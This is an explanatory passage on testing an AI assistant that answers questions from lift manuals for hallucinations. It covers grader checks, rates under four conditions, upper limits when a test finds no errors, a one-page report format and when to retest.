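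An AI grader marks the lift company's answers. In each condition, people check every answer the grader flags and 100 of those it passes, without seeing its verdict. The company then corrects the rates as described earlier. The people find no hallucinations among the passed answers they check, but in any one condition the grader could still have missed a hallucination in up to about 3% of the answers it passed, which the company accepts for ordinary questions.

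### The results

The table gives the rates after the human checks. The last column combines answerable questions and probes in the nine-to-one ratio found in real use.

| Condition | Share of use | Hallucinated, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Answered a probe anyway | Hallucination rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One manual, neutral question | 50% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 2.4% |
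| One manual, false assumption | 10% | 6% | 4% | 14% | 6.8% |
| Several manuals, neutral question | 30% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 5.7% |
| Several manuals, false assumption | 10% | 14% | 7% | 30% | 15.6% |

The overall rate is 5.2% when the four conditions are weighted by how common they are in use, with a margin of error of about one percentage point from the choice of questions. It would be 7.6% if all four were equally common. The weighted rate meets the company's overall target of 7%, but the rate for the condition that combines a false assumption with several manuals exceeds the company's 10% limit.

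Testing one change at a time would have missed this problem. From a starting rate of 2.4%, a false assumption in the question adds 4.4 percentage points when there is one manual, and extra manuals add 3.3 points when the question is neutral. If these effects simply added together, the rate with both changes would be 10.1%, but the measured rate is 15.6%. The difference of 5.5 points has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

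The company might respond by making the assistant pick the most relevant manual before it answers. It would need new questions to test the fix, because its staff would already have studied the old failures.

### No errors in 300 questions

People grade all the answers to a separate set of 300 questions about weight limits, and none contains a hallucination. The assistant passes the hard gate, but its true hallucination rate may not be zero. If the rate were *r*, the chance of no hallucinations in 300 independent questions would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If engineers ask 2,000 such questions a year, they could still get up to about 20 wrong weight limits.

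When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of questions gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. After 50 questions without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an error.

IMDA's guide mistakenly gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. Running 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. Testing alone is seldom practical for errors this rare. The lift company could instead have the assistant show the page with the weight limit and never write the number itself.

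### A one-page report

A reader should be able to judge the result, or repeat the test, from a single page and the records behind it.

| Item | Entry for the lift company |
| --- | --- |
| System | Model and version, provider, standing instructions, search settings, temperature, reasoning effort, software version and test dates |
| Definition | An answer with at least one claim, presented as fact, that the current manuals don't support |
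| Questions | 2,000, of which 400 were fabrication probes; four from each of 500 manuals |
| Hallucination rate | 5.2% of questions in ordinary use, margin one point; 2.4% to 15.6% by condition |
| Abstentions | 5.5% of answerable questions in ordinary use |
| Consistency | 16% of the questions run five times produced at least one hallucination |
| Grader | Name and version; people checked every flag and found no misses in 400 passed answers |
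| Severe errors | None in 300 questions about weight limits; true rate could be up to 1% |
| Decision | Passed overall; failed for false assumptions with several manuals |
| Not tested | Scanned manuals, follow-up questions and languages other than English |

Listing wrong answers and abstentions separately also lets readers apply their own penalty for errors. The International Network advises testers to keep the full logs, including the grader's, because averages can hide faults such as a misunderstood instruction.

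### When to test again

The company should retest the system after any change to the model, its standing instructions, the search step or the way the system divides up the manuals. It should also retest after adding a large batch of new manuals, especially if their layout is different, and after updating the software that runs the model, which Roig suspected of changing one model's fabrication rate. If the company replaces only the grader, it can keep the old answers, but people must check the new grader in every condition.

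If engineers start using the assistant differently, the company may only need to recalculate the overall rate. Suppose questions that combine a false assumption with several manuals rise from 10% to 30% of use, while neutral questions about one manual fall from 50% to 30%. The overall rate becomes 7.8%, which is above the pass mark even though the assistant hasn't changed. But if engineers start uploading photographs of damaged parts, the company must test that new condition.

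Providers can also change a model without telling customers. To catch this, the company can ask the assistant the same 200 questions every week. Reusing the questions removes the variation between them, so a change is easier to see. A jump in the error rate from 5% to 12% would probably stand out, but a rise from 5% to 6% would be only two more wrong answers, which could easily be chance.
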